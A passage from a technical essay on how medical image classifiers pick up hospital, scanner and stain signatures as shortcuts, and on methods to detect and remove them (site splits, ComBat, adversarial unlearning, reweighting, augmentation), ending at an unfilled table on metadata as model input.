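The hospital alone scores so well because most of the pairs behind the AUC cross hospitals. If the test set had the same prevalence as the full data, about 73% of the pairs would match a sick patient from Mount Sinai with a healthy one from the NIH. The network scored only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH, about the same as networks trained on one hospital (0.802 and 0.750). To reach 0.931 overall, it must have ranked about 98% of the cross-hospital pairs correctly. (The 73% and 98% are calculations from the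 published figures.)

The drop from 0.931 internally to 0.815 in Indiana is therefore good evidence that pooling inflated the internal score, but not that the shortcut made predictions worse in Indiana. The Indiana score is close to the one within Mount Sinai, and higher than either single-hospital network achieved in Indiana. With only 39 pneumonia cases there, its confidence interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

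Part of the difference in prevalence was real, because most of the Mount Sinai images came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. But the hospitals also labelled images differently. At Mount Sinai, an image counted as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. So the hospital affected the label directly, as annotators with different standards do. This is a second reason its name would fail the preserving condition.

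Early COVID-19 detectors had a more extreme version of the problem. Many developers took their positive images from one source and their negative images from another, as DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) point out in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. DeGrave and colleagues reproduced this by combining 408 radiographs from a COVID-19 collection, gathered from publications and websites, with 112,120 negative radiographs from the NIH.

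The source then almost determines the label, so using it as $Z$ would be little better than using the label itself. This problem has to be fixed during data collection. DeGrave and Janizek advise that every institution in a study supply both positive and negative cases (Physics World, *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*).

### What gives the hospital away

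Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital system from the radiograph. It was correct for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image to indicate left or right, which differs between hospitals. Cropping out the marker would not have been enough, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, the network could identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence from each of about 36 regions on average. They suspect that differences in acquisition, image processing and compression are responsible.

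Such clues also exist within a single hospital. The same team's network classified all 6,254 test images from Mount Sinai's portable radiographs correctly as inpatient or emergency. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they inspected the images manually. Pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1%, compared with 32.8%), so the scanner was correlated with the disease.

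*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech et al., 2019) found similar traces in 23,602 hip radiographs from Mount Sinai's health system. Its models distinguished the two most common scanners with an AUC of 1.00 and the two most common manufacturers with an AUC of 0.98. They also predicted whether a doctor had marked the scan as a priority, with an AUC of 0.79.

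Positioning is another source of shortcuts. In DeGrave and colleagues' data, patients' shoulders tended to sit higher in the frame in COVID-positive images. The brightness of the image borders also differed between collections.

Tissue slides carry a signature of the hospital whose laboratory prepared them. Hospitals differ in whether they freeze tissue or fix it in formalin, how strong their dyes are, how long they stain, and which scanners and file compression they use. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, measured this signature in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive to which many hospitals contributed. For six types of cancer, a neural network identified the contributing hospital with an average AUC between 0.964 and 0.998. A model given the patients' clinical characteristics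 instead of the slides had an average AUC of 0.623, so differences between patients probably explain little of the signature.

Standardizing the stain colours lowered the AUC, but the average stayed above 0.85 for every cancer and every method tried. These methods make average colours more alike but barely change image texture. Howard and colleagues think staining is the main source of the signature, but they did not test compression separately, and they mention earlier work in which it had a strong effect.

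### From decoding to use

Even if one network can identify the hospital, a diagnostic network may not use that information. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the link between hospital and disease, or the clue that identifies the hospital, and see whether the diagnosis changes.

Zech and colleagues varied how strongly hospital was associated with pneumonia, training a network on each of five groups of 20,000 patients. Half the patients in each group came from each of two hospitals, and 5% of the group had pneumonia. The groups differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

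| Pneumonia at the NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The balanced group shows that a hospital's signature can be decodable from images without the network using it to predict pneumonia. The group's images came from the same two hospitals and presumably carried the same signatures, but the signatures no longer predicted pneumonia, and the network did equally well on internal and external data. As the imbalance grew, the internal score rose, which is strong evidence that the network was using the signatures.

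The Indiana scores are lower in all four unbalanced groups than in the balanced one, as expected if relying on the hospital leads a model to rely less on the signs of disease. This part of the evidence is weaker because the confidence intervals overlap widely and the published tests compare internal with external scores, not the Indiana scores with one another.

Badgeley and colleagues kept the same fracture model but changed the comparison group. They matched each of the 207 test images that showed a fracture with a fracture-free image from a patient who was similar in certain respects. A model that detects the fracture itself should still rank the two images correctly.

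| Variables matched | AUC |
|---|---|
| None (random selection) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All patient variables, including pain and a recent fall | 0.67 |
| Patient variables and hospital process, including the scanner | 0.52 |

With full matching, the model was no better than guessing. The experiment doesn't isolate the scanner's contribution, because matching on symptoms also happened to equalize the odds of fracture on the two most common scanners. Matching on age and sex alone would not have revealed the problem.

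This model's design made a shortcut likely. Badgeley and colleagues used a network pretrained on everyday photographs, shrank each radiograph to 299 × 299 pixels and summarized the network's output in ten numbers that captured the largest differences between images. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of those numbers. Only 572 training images showed a fracture, so the model had little chance of learning to recognize fractures.

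The same test gave a different result for a hip-fracture model that Gale and colleagues had developed in Australia, whose AUC was 0.99 with both random and matched controls. That model first cropped the image to the hip joint, which removes markers at the edges, and kept a much higher resolution. The test was less strict because fewer variables were available for matching, but the contrast suggests that models can avoid relying on the scanner.

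In one edit, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left–right markers of a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative radiograph. The negative image's predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. The positive image's probability fell only to about 99%, so the marker was not the network's only evidence. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. Moving the shoulders to the top of a negative image also raised the predicted probability, but it stayed below 1%.

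They also trained a generative network to make negative images look positive and vice versa. It altered the lungs, where signs of the disease appear, but also the markers and the image borders. The diagnostic networks usually assigned the altered images to the opposite class. This confirms that the diagnostic networks relied on something the generator had changed, but it doesn't show how much weight they gave the lungs compared with the markers.

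### Random splits and splits by site

A random split puts images from every hospital into both the training and test sets. A model that has learned which hospitals have many cases therefore scores higher on the test set. Knowing this doesn't help if the test set contains only hospitals absent from training.

Howard and colleagues compared the two approaches on 58 characteristics of tumours and patients in TCGA. In both, they divided the slides into three parts and tested on each part in turn, but the second approach kept all the slides from a hospital in the same part. Assigning hospitals at random could leave one part with hardly any cases, so they used quadratic programming to find the assignment that made the parts most alike. The parts matched perfectly for 32 characteristics and poorly for seven, all in colorectal cancer.

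Of the 56 characteristics that the models could predict with the ordinary split, 51 had a lower AUC with the split by site, and 20 were no longer predictable. The average drop in AUC across all 58 characteristics was 0.069. The table shows some of the largest drops and, in the last row, a moderate one.

| Characteristic | Cancer | Ordinary split | Split by site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry | Breast | 0.798 | 0.507 |
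| Genetic ancestry | Lung, squamous cell | 0.789 | 0.504 |
| *RHOA* mutation | Head and neck | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| *ALK* fusion | Lung, squamous cell | 0.678 | 0.404 |
| Mucinous tissue type | Colorectal | 0.788 | 0.712 |

A drop in accuracy does not prove that a model used a shortcut, because an unfamiliar stain can also lower it, as may have happened on Camelyon17. But an unfamiliar stain should affect every prediction from the same slides, and the scores for tumour grade in head and neck cancer and for the protein HER2 in breast cancer did not fall. Scores for most other characteristics that pathologists can see under the microscope fell only a little. The score for ancestry, which varies greatly between hospitals' catchment areas, fell to the level of guessing. The values below 0.5 may be due to chance, since some of the mutations are rare.

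Howard and colleagues also looked at slides from the University of Chicago, the only site contributing breast cancer slides where most patients were of African ancestry. Models trained with the ordinary split wrongly assigned African ancestry to patients of European ancestry there more often than models trained with the split by site. One would expect this if the models had associated Chicago's staining with African ancestry. However, the test included only three patients of European ancestry, so the result is less certain than it looks from the number of image tiles (2,206).

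Splitting by site also needs only the hospital's name, which doesn't have to meet the preserving condition because it just determines which images are held out. The method can still mislead if a real biological association occurs at only one hospital, because a model cannot learn it from the others.

### Shortcuts that survive an outside test

In the COVID-19 audit, DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on two data sets and tested each on the other. The second set was meant to be cleaner, with positive and negative images from the same region of Spain. AUC fell from 0.992 on internal test data to 0.76 on external data in one case, and from 0.995 to 0.70 in the other. The gap was similar for simpler networks, and when the positive test cases were limited to those in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

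The cleaner set still took its positive and negative images from different collections. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that test for specific differences between the positive and negative images in a collection. They found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, which computer scientists assembled, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. One of the three, BIMCV, comes from the project that supplied the positive images for the Spanish set. The problem in the Spanish set may therefore have come from pairing those images with another collection, although BIMCV could also contain shortcuts that these networks don't test for.

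Even the external scores may be too high because, as DeGrave and colleagues warn, a shortcut can also work in the new hospital. If men are more likely than women to have COVID-19 in both places, a network that recognizes sex from the radiograph will do better than chance in both without detecting the disease. They found that networks could recognize sex in unfamiliar data, and that the difference in shoulder position appeared in both data sets.

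An outside test would probably expose a network that relied on the direction of the X-ray beam, another cue examined in the study, because the cue's association with COVID-19 reverses between the two data sets. In the first, front-to-back images made up 26% of the COVID-19 collection and 40% of the negative one. In the Spanish set, they made up 58% of the COVID-19 images and 5% of the negative ones. A network that had learned this cue from one set would therefore do worse on the other.

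Zech and colleagues give a clinical example of a shortcut that works across hospitals. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so many radiographs of collapsed lungs show a tube. A model that detects tubes could score well at any hospital where this is normal practice, but miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. Splitting the data by hospital cannot reveal this shortcut, because the link between tube and label is the same everywhere. The tube would even meet the definition of an invariant feature used in invariant learning.

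### Site information in pretrained and foundation models

Many medical models now start from a pretrained network, whose features may already contain information about the site an image came from. *Biased data, biased AI* reports a test of this on 8,579 TCGA slides from more than 140 institutions. Features from a network pretrained on non-medical images identified the institution with 70% accuracy. Features from KimiaNet, a network of the same design trained to classify cancer types on TCGA images, reached more than 86%.

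Neither network had been trained to recognize institutions. KimiaNet's higher figure could mean that it learned site signatures as a shortcut to the cancer type. It could also be harmless, because if some institutions contributed only certain cancers, features that distinguish cancers would also help identify the institution. Comparing institutions within one cancer type would separate the two explanations, and splitting the training and test data by site would show whether the cancer predictions depend on the signature.

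Foundation models, which developers pretrain for reuse on many tasks, need not encode the scanner strongly. In *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization*, Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026) report that the features of one such model, anatomix, stay nearly the same across scanners and types of scan. Anatomix was trained entirely on synthetic three-dimensional images. But a model that used only these features outlined organs and other structures no better than one trained on the original images with heavy augmentation.

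A model given both the stable features and the original image relied on the image and failed under new conditions. Diaz and colleagues prevented this by hiding random parts of the input during training, which forced the model to use both. Their method doesn't use environment labels, because clinical data sets often lack reliable metadata.

Their causal diagram has an arrow from the environment to the unstable features but none to the label. This assumption may be reasonable for outlining an organ that every patient has, but it would not fit the pneumonia data, where the hospital was strongly related to the label.

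## Clinical experiments: hospital and scanner as environment labels

Researchers can also use hospital or scanner labels to help remove the shortcuts that hospitals and scanners create. They can subtract each site's effect from the measurements, train a network to learn features that don't reveal the scanner, or reweight the patients so that site and disease become unrelated. They can also artificially vary the appearance of the images, which does not require site labels.

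### ComBat

ComBat, a method that began in genetics, adjusts measurements already extracted from the images, such as the thickness of the cortex in each brain region. *Harmonization of Brain Diffusion MRI* writes its model for site $s$, person $p$ and measurement $v$ as

$$y_{spv} = \alpha_v + X_{sp}\beta_v + \gamma_{sv} + \delta_{sv}\,\varepsilon_{spv}.$$

Here $\alpha_v$ is the overall average, $X_{sp}$ holds the covariates whose effects the user wants to keep, such as age and sex, and $\beta_v$ holds those effects. The site shifts the measurement by $\gamma_{sv}$ and multiplies the noise $\varepsilon_{spv}$ by $\delta_{sv}$.

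ComBat first fits the average, the covariate effects and each site's shift by least squares. It then subtracts the average and the covariate effects and divides by the standard deviation of the residuals, as *Distributed Harmonization* describes. It estimates each site's shift and multiplier from these standardized values. Estimates from a site with few patients are noisy, so ComBat assumes that a site's effects on different measurements follow a common distribution and pulls each estimate toward it (an empirical Bayes approach). Finally, it removes the shift and the multiplier and adds the average and the covariate effects back.

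*A generalizable normative deep autoencoder for brain morphological anomaly detection* applied a variant of ComBat to brain measurements from eight sites. A classifier trained to identify the site had an average F1 score of 95% before the correction and 23% after it. The sites no longer differed significantly among healthy volunteers, but differences in cortical thickness and grey matter remained among patients with bipolar disorder. These could be leftover scanner effects or real differences between the patients each site recruited.

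The correction can also go wrong. In *Improved injury detection through harmonizing multi-site neuroimaging data after experimental TBI*, a three-site study of experimental brain injury, one measure still differed between sites after harmonization because the uninjured controls at one site had much higher and more variable values. For another measure, harmonization produced a difference between injured and uninjured groups at day 30 that was absent from the original data. This difference may be a real effect that site noise had hidden, or an artefact. *Characterization of the effects of outliers on ComBat harmonization* simulated three sites and found that outliers making up 1% of the sample left the affected sites' data too tightly clustered. Outliers inflate a site's estimated multiplier, and dividing by it compresses the site's other values.

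ComBat is awkward to use for diagnosis at a new hospital. It needs data from that hospital to estimate the shift and the multiplier. If diagnosis is one of the covariates, ComBat also needs each new patient's diagnosis, which is what the model is supposed to predict.

### When site and disease go together

An invented example shows why the choice of covariates matters. A disease thins the cortex by 0.20 mm, and scanner B reads 0.10 mm lower than scanner A. Each scanner examines the same number of people, but patients make up 10% of those at A and 90% of those at B. The table gives the difference in cortical thickness between all healthy people and all patients, with ComBat simplified to correct only the shift between scanners.

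| Analysis | Apparent thinning |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.28 mm |
| ComBat without diagnosis as a covariate | 0.07 mm |
| ComBat with diagnosis as a covariate | 0.20 mm |

ComBat finds the correct value when it is given the diagnosis, because it can then compare patients with healthy people on the same scanner. Otherwise, it treats the whole difference between the scanners' averages as a scanner effect and removes most of the disease signal along with it.

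If only healthy people were scanned on scanner A and only patients on scanner B, the averages would differ by 0.30 mm, and any division of that difference between scanner and disease would fit the data equally well. No method could separate the two effects from these data, however many people took part. Adding a third site with both patients and healthy people would let ComBat separate them, but only under its assumption that the disease has the same effect at every site.

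Between these extremes, the user has to make a judgement, because variance shared by site and diagnosis cannot be assigned to either with certainty (*Site effects how-to and when*). Adding the estimated disease effect back to the data, as ComBat does, can make later tests overconfident, because the correction has shrunk the noise around that effect. The paper argues that leaving the estimate out may be safest, although this makes real effects harder to detect.

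*ComBatLS* reports an experiment that varied the overlap directly, with sex in place of disease. The researchers divided UK Biobank participants between two artificial sites. One had equal numbers of men and women, and the share of men at the other ranged from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points. ComBatLS is a version of ComBat designed to preserve covariates' effects on the spread of a measurement as well as its average. When the second site was unbalanced, it placed people within the population's range more accurately than ordinary ComBat did for most brain measurements. Even at 0 or 100%, the difference between men and women could still be estimated from the balanced site, so the experiment did not test the case where the effects of site and sex cannot be separated.

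Many favourable results come from data without this difficulty. *Increased power by harmonizing structural MRI site differences* compared patients with schizophrenia and healthy controls in ENIGMA, an international brain-imaging consortium. Every site had a roughly similar mix of patients and controls, and the paper leaves confounding between site and other variables to future work.

### Adversarial removal of scanner information

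A neural network that works directly on images has no fixed list of measurements to correct. Dinsdale, Jenkinson and Namburete (2021), in *Deep learning-based unlearning of dataset bias for MRI harmonisation and confound removal*, instead make the network's internal features uninformative about the scanner. They first train the network on its main task, together with a second network that identifies the scanner from the features. Each subsequent batch then involves three updates:

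1. The feature extractor and the predictor learn the main task, with each scanner's average loss counting equally.
2. The scanner classifier learns to identify the scanner, while the features stay fixed.
3. The feature extractor changes so that the classifier gives all $N$ scanners the same probability.

The third update minimizes a "confusion loss",

$$-\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{1}{N}\log p_{s,k},$$

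where $S$ is the number of images and $p_{s,k}$ the probability that the classifier gives scanner $k$ for image $s$. The loss is lowest when every probability is $1/N$. Dinsdale and colleagues also tried the more common approach of rewarding the features for making the classifier wrong. With two scanners, the classifier ended up right only 7.2% of the time. That is not a success, because reversing its answers would identify the scanner 92.8% of the time.

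"Deep learning-based unlearning of dataset bias for MRI harmonisation and confound removal" tests unlearning, which removes scanner information from a network's features, mainly on predicting a person's age from a brain scan. The training data were 5,508 scans from UK Biobank, 813 from OASIS and 452 from the Whitehall II study, with a different scanner for each data set. A classifier could identify the scanner from the features 96% of the time before unlearning and 34% afterwards, where guessing would give 33%. The age error, averaged over the three data sets, fell from 3.44 to 3.28 years, but giving the scanners equal weight had already lowered it to 3.36 without unlearning.

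The harder test is a scanner absent from training. The table gives the average error in years.

| Training data | Test data | Ordinary training | Equal weight per scanner | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS, Whitehall | UK Biobank | 5.71 | 4.56 | 3.38 |
| UK Biobank, Whitehall | OASIS | 4.45 | 4.19 | 4.07 |
| UK Biobank, OASIS | Whitehall | 4.71 | 4.56 | 4.60 |

The evidence is mixed for Dinsdale and colleagues' conclusion that unlearning makes the features more general with every pair of training sets. Beyond the effect of equal weighting, unlearning reduced the error by 0.12 years on OASIS and not at all on Whitehall. The large gain on UK Biobank also needs confirmation. The error of 3.38 years and its standard deviation of 2.64 are identical to those of the model that had UK Biobank scans in its training set, so one of the entries may be a copying error.

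They also applied the method to ABIDE, a collection from 16 scanners, some with as few as 27 training scans. Scanner identification accuracy fell from 55.9% to 6.4%, close to the 6.25% expected from guessing, and the error in predicted age fell at every site except one with much older participants.

How much scanner information a network retains depends on where the scanner classifier is attached. In a network that outlines brain tissue, attaching it at the narrowest layer left the scanner identifiable from the final layer with 100% accuracy, because connections that bypass the narrow layer carried the information forward. Attaching it at the final layer lowered this accuracy to 51%. The outlines were no better than with ordinary training when both scanners had labelled images, but they were considerably better when one scanner had few or none.

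In *Scanner invariant representations for diffusion MRI harmonization*, Moyer, Ver Steeg and colleagues (2020) also reconstruct an image from features that carry no information about the site. An image computed only from these features cannot contain more site information than they do, so other software can use it.

### Varying the overlap between scanner and age

Dinsdale and colleagues then made scanner correlate with age by selecting UK Biobank and OASIS participants so that the two groups' age ranges overlapped by only 5, 10 or 15 years. They tested on the full age range. They tried unlearning the scanner on all training images, and also only on images of people in the shared age range, while still using everyone to learn the main task. Each cell gives the errors in years on UK Biobank and OASIS, in that order.

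| Overlap | Ordinary training | Unlearning on everyone | Unlearning on shared ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 16.5 / 15.5 | 6.11 / 4.44 | 5.49 / 4.37 |
| 10 years | 9.66 / 13.6 | 4.20 / 4.29 | 3.93 / 4.04 |
| 15 years | 8.91 / 10.4 | 3.82 / 4.39 | 3.75 / 3.99 |

Restricting the unlearning to shared ages gave the lowest error in every case. Within that range, age is less predictive of the scanner, so the network can discard scanner information while losing less information about age. Unlearning on the full data sets, where ages overlap less, gave higher errors of 3.41 and 3.79 years. The improvement over ordinary training probably overstates the benefit of unlearning, because the comparison does not appear to include a model that weights the scanners equally without unlearning.

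In another experiment, 80% of the younger participants were women and 80% of the older ones were men, and the network was trained to unlearn both scanner and sex. Unlearning sex using all participants made training unstable after about five epochs (passes through the data) and raised the errors from 3.45 and 4.85 years to 5.25 and 5.62. Unlearning it using a subset with equal numbers of men and women at each age gave errors of 3.53 and 4.53 years and reduced the accuracy of sex identification from 95% to 54%.

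For a disease, the equivalent would be to unlearn the scanner only on healthy controls. This requires scans of healthy controls from every scanner, but the controls can come from outside the study if the scanner and its settings were the same. If the groups do not overlap at all, Dinsdale and colleagues see such additional data as the only solution.

### Reweighting combined with a matching penalty

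Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, deal with the association between disease and metadata by weighting the patients before they ask for invariance. They assume that the label $Y$ and a binary auxiliary variable $V$ both influence the image, and that the two are correlated without either causing the other. Each example receives the weight

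$$u(y, v) = \frac{P(y)\,P(v)}{P(y, v)},$$

which makes $Y$ and $V$ independent in the weighted data. It is the prevalence remedy described earlier, with the overall prevalence as the target.

Weights alone would remove the incentive to use the shortcut if data were unlimited, but they make the results noisy. The method therefore adds a penalty on the difference between the features of the two groups:

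$$\min_{w, \Phi} \sum_i u_i\, \ell\big(w(\Phi(x_i)), y_i\big) + \lambda\, \mathrm{MMD}^2\big(\Phi_{V=0}, \Phi_{V=1}\big).$$

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the largest difference between the two groups in the average value of any function from a chosen family. For a rich enough family, it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The penalty also uses the weights, and without them it would have the same weakness as CORAL when prevalence differs between the groups.

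Makar and colleagues prove that if the discrepancy is at most $\tau$, changing the link between $V$ and $Y$ raises the loss by less than $2\tau$ compared with data in which the two are independent. The proof assumes that the features fully determine the label.

They tested the method on CheXpert, a public collection of chest radiographs, with sex as $V$. They left out most women without pneumonia, so that 90% of the women in the training data had the disease, compared with 10% of the men and 30% of patients overall. The formula then gives each healthy woman a weight of 7 and each woman with pneumonia a weight of 0.33. Healthy women make up 2.5% of the data but carry 17.5% of the weight. If 99% of the women had pneumonia, each healthy woman would have a weight of 70. If all of them did, there would be no healthy women to reweight, so the method requires every combination of label and auxiliary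 variable to occur.

The table shows the AUC on test data with the same link between sex and pneumonia as in training, and on test data in which half of each sex had pneumonia.

| Method | Same link | No link |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Penalty without weights | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Penalty within each label, without weights | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Ordinary training | 0.71 | 0.62 |
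| REx | 0.60 | 0.57 |

When the link was absent, the full method beat weighting alone by 0.06, about three standard errors over five runs. Its lead of 0.13 over ordinary training is less informative, because that baseline seems to have trained badly. It scored only 0.71 when the shortcut still worked, where ordinary training should do well.

REx came last because, according to Makar and colleagues, it enforces invariance without correcting for the association between sex and disease, which necessarily lowers its accuracy. This is consistent with the results on Camelyon17, where IRM and CORAL used hospitals as environments and scored below ERM at the test hospital.

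Part of the advantage may come from how they choose settings. They first reject every model whose discrepancy on held-out data differs significantly from zero, then choose the most accurate of the rest. Choosing by accuracy alone would favour models that use the shortcut, since the held-out data contain it too. In a separate test on bird photographs, this procedure improved robustness more than the weighted penalty did alone.

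All the test images came from CheXpert, so the experiment does not show how the model would perform at another hospital. Extending the method from two sexes to many hospitals would also take a lot of work. With a separate penalty for each pair, ten hospitals would require 45 penalties, and the data from every hospital would have to include both healthy and diseased patients.

### Augmentation that imitates scanners and stains

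Augmentation randomly changes the training images in the ways that scanners or laboratories are thought to differ. Randomly changing stain colour had already worked well on Camelyon17.

Diaz and colleagues compared several such techniques on three-dimensional scans. GIN passes each image through randomly chosen filters that change brightness and texture but not anatomy. GIN+IPA also mixes the altered versions across different parts of the image. MixUp combines training images with one another. MaskGen, their own method described earlier, trains on both the image and stable features with random parts hidden. The table gives the Dice score, which measures how well the predicted outline overlaps the correct one (100 is a perfect match).

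| Method | Prostate MRI, new sites | Same, five training patients | Abdominal organs, CT to MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM with strong standard augmentation | 83.0 | 27.8 | 57.4 |
| GIN | 82.1 | 20.3 | 65.1 |
| GIN+IPA | 84.1 | 27.9 | 66.5 |
| MixUp | 82.5 | 53.2 | 61.5 |
| MaskGen | 84.7 | 64.2 | 67.5 |

When the test scans came from new sites and labelled data were plentiful, all five methods were within three points of one another. Augmentation that changes brightness and texture helped much more when the type of scan changed from CT to MRI, which alters the image far more than a change of hospital does. However, this augmentation slows training. GIN+IPA added 450% to the training time, compared with 26% for MaskGen on one data set.

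Standard augmentation may explain much of the robustness at new sites. nnU-Net, a widely used program with its own augmentation settings, scored 71.6 on the prostate scans, 11 points below ERM with the stronger augmentation. The two also differ in network design, so augmentation may not explain the whole gap.

### Is invariance enough?

Diaz and colleagues object that a model restricted to stable features has a ceiling. If $X_s$ are the stable features and $X_u$ the unstable ones, the lowest cross-entropy loss attainable from the stable features is $H(Y \mid X_s)$ in every environment. In their theory, the unstable features always carry some further information about the label, so for every environment $e$

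$$H_e(Y \mid X_s, X_u) < H(Y \mid X_s).$$

The inequality is correct, but they infer too much from it. The left side is the loss of the best predictor for environment $e$, and the best predictor for another environment may weight the unstable features differently. A model trained at one hospital and used at another can therefore do worse than the stable features alone. The case for MaskGen thus depends on the experiments. MaskGen had the best average rank across six data sets, 1.5 compared with 2.5 for GIN+IPA, but its lead over GIN+IPA when the site changed was only 0.6 points, about one standard error.

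Many clinical data sets lack reliable metadata, which is a good reason to develop methods that do not need environment labels. But Diaz and colleagues compared their method only with others that do not require these labels, so the experiments do not show that such methods are better than those that use labels when good records exist.

*Who Needs Labels?* (Gardès, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary fine-tuning with methods that align features across environments, all starting from the same large pretrained network. Two of these methods, CORAL and DANN, had access to unlabelled images from the test environments. Even so, they scored 41.1 and 50.2 on a microscopy task, compared with 52.6 for ordinary fine-tuning. On satellite images, they raised worst-group accuracy from 40.5% to about 46%. So whether aligning features helps in new environments depends on the data, as it did in the tests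 on unseen brain scanners.

### Which field to use

Researchers define a site in different ways. Dinsdale and colleagues count two protocols on one machine as two scanners. *Cross-Sectional and Longitudinal Hippocampal Atrophy, Not Cortical Thinning* treats each scanner at a hospital as a separate site in ComBat. *DeepComBat*, a neural-network version of ComBat, divides 663 participants into only two batches, one for Siemens scanners and one for all other makes. A finer division can correct differences that a coarser one averages over, but each group then has fewer people and is more likely to contain only patients or only controls.

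None of these studies compares hospital, scanner model, protocol and date on the same patients. Gardès and colleagues came closest when they adapted a pretrained network to new kinds of images without task labels. For each metadata field, they trained the features once to predict it and once to hide it.

In their microscopy data, the obvious candidate for removal was the plate, the tray on which a laboratory processes a batch of samples. Hiding the plate lowered the score by 0.51 points, and predicting it raised the score by 0.31. Both changes are smaller than the standard deviation of 0.7 points between complete runs, so the scores alone settle little. The metadata give a clearer reason for caution. Gardès and colleagues measured how much of the uncertainty about one field $Y$ another field $X$ removes:

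$$U(Y \mid X) = 1 - \frac{H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)}.$$

Knowing the plate removes 99.9% of the uncertainty about the cell type and 65% of the uncertainty about the antibody, which determines the protein the image shows. Hiding the plate would therefore also hide information the task requires. The calculation takes minutes and requires no training, and the same formula can measure how much of the uncertainty about a diagnosis is removed by knowing the hospital or scanner.

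On chest radiographs from a single hospital, the most useful metadata field was the view position, such as front-to-back. Training the features to predict it gave an AUC of 81.7%, compared with 81.1% without metadata. When the researchers applied the adapted network to CheXpert, which comes from another hospital, it reached 88.0%, compared with 87.3% for a network adapted with diagnostic labels. They did not report a CheXpert result for a network adapted without metadata, so the gain may not come from the view position.

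The Group DRO experiments compare metadata fields within one method. On satellite images, grouping by year gave 46.4% accuracy in the worst region, and grouping by region gave 44.6%. In microscopy, grouping by the 35 cell types scored 52.6, which only equalled ordinary fine-tuning, and grouping by the 1,457 plates scored 50.8.

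## Comparisons: giving metadata to the model instead of removing its influence

Invariant learning discards any feature whose relation to the label changes with the metadata, which can waste useful information. In the Colored MNIST test data, colour matches the label only 10% of the time, and a model that relies on shape is right 75% of the time. A model that also received the reliability of colour in each environment could predict the opposite of the label associated with the colour and be right 90% of the time. But a model can't infer this reversal from the training environments, where colour matches the label 80% and 90% of the time. Giving metadata to the model therefore helps only if the metadata show how the new environment differs.

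### Posterior drift and its theorem

Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, study what they call posterior drift, where the best prediction for the same input differs substantially between environments. In one example, five annotators rated a sentence about old people's appearance. Two called it very positive, two somewhat positive and one very negative. A model that receives only the sentence must give the same answer for all five annotators.

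Their theory treats environments as random draws from a population and assumes that any new environment comes from the same population. The metadata $M$ describe the environment in part, and add nothing about the inputs and labels once one knows the environment itself. Let $f_{\text{pool}}(x)$ be the most likely label given the input alone and $f_M(x, m)$ the most likely label given the input and the metadata, with error rates $R_{\text{pool}}$ and $R_M$. The margin $\gamma(x, m)$ is the difference in probability between the most likely label and the runner-up, given both. The first theorem is

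$$\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma(X, M)\,\mathbf{1}\{f_{\text{pool}} \neq f_M\}\big] \;\leq\; R_{\text{pool}} - R_M \;\leq\; P(f_{\text{pool}} \neq f_M).$$

Where the two predictors disagree, the pooled answer is at best the runner-up given the metadata, so it costs at least the margin.

The second theorem assumes that the margin is at least $\gamma$ everywhere. It also assumes that two metadata values, drawn independently for the same input, lead to different best answers with probability at least $\epsilon$. Then

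$$R_{\text{pool}} - R_M \geq \frac{\gamma \epsilon}{2}.$$

The pooled predictor makes the same prediction for an input regardless of its metadata. Its predictions must therefore differ from the informed predictor's at least half as often as the informed predictor's own predictions differ between metadata values.

The two hospitals with 30% and 1% prevalence illustrate the gain, using figures calculated here rather than taken from the paper. A patient with the finding has a 68% probability of having the disease at the first hospital and 5% at the second. With equal numbers of patients from each, the pooled probability is 48%, just under half, so the best pooled rule never diagnoses the disease and is wrong in 15.5% of cases. A model that also receives the hospital's name diagnoses the disease only in patients with the finding at the first hospital, and is wrong in 11.5% of cases. This is a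 gain of 4 percentage points, while the second theorem guarantees a gain of at least 1.3.

The theorems concern average error with unlimited data, whereas invariant learning aims for a low worst-case loss. If prevalence at the first hospital fell to 1%, the informed model would be wrong in 10.4% of cases there, compared with 1% for the pooled rule. A hospital's name would also be useless if that hospital were absent from training, but an estimate of its prevalence would still be useful.

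If a single classifier is best in every environment, metadata cannot lower the error of a sufficiently flexible model. Zhu and colleagues think the existence of such a classifier is why ERM is so hard to beat on image benchmarks. This explains why metadata would add little as an input there, but not why ERM has large losses at new hospitals, where the trained model has evidently not learned that classifier.

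### Tests with annotators, reviewers and image styles

Zhu and colleagues compared ERM on the input alone with ERM on the input and metadata. For text, they wrote the metadata into the prompt. PACS is a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, with one style held out at a time. DINOv3 is a family of pretrained image networks.

| Task | Metadata | Input alone | Input and metadata |
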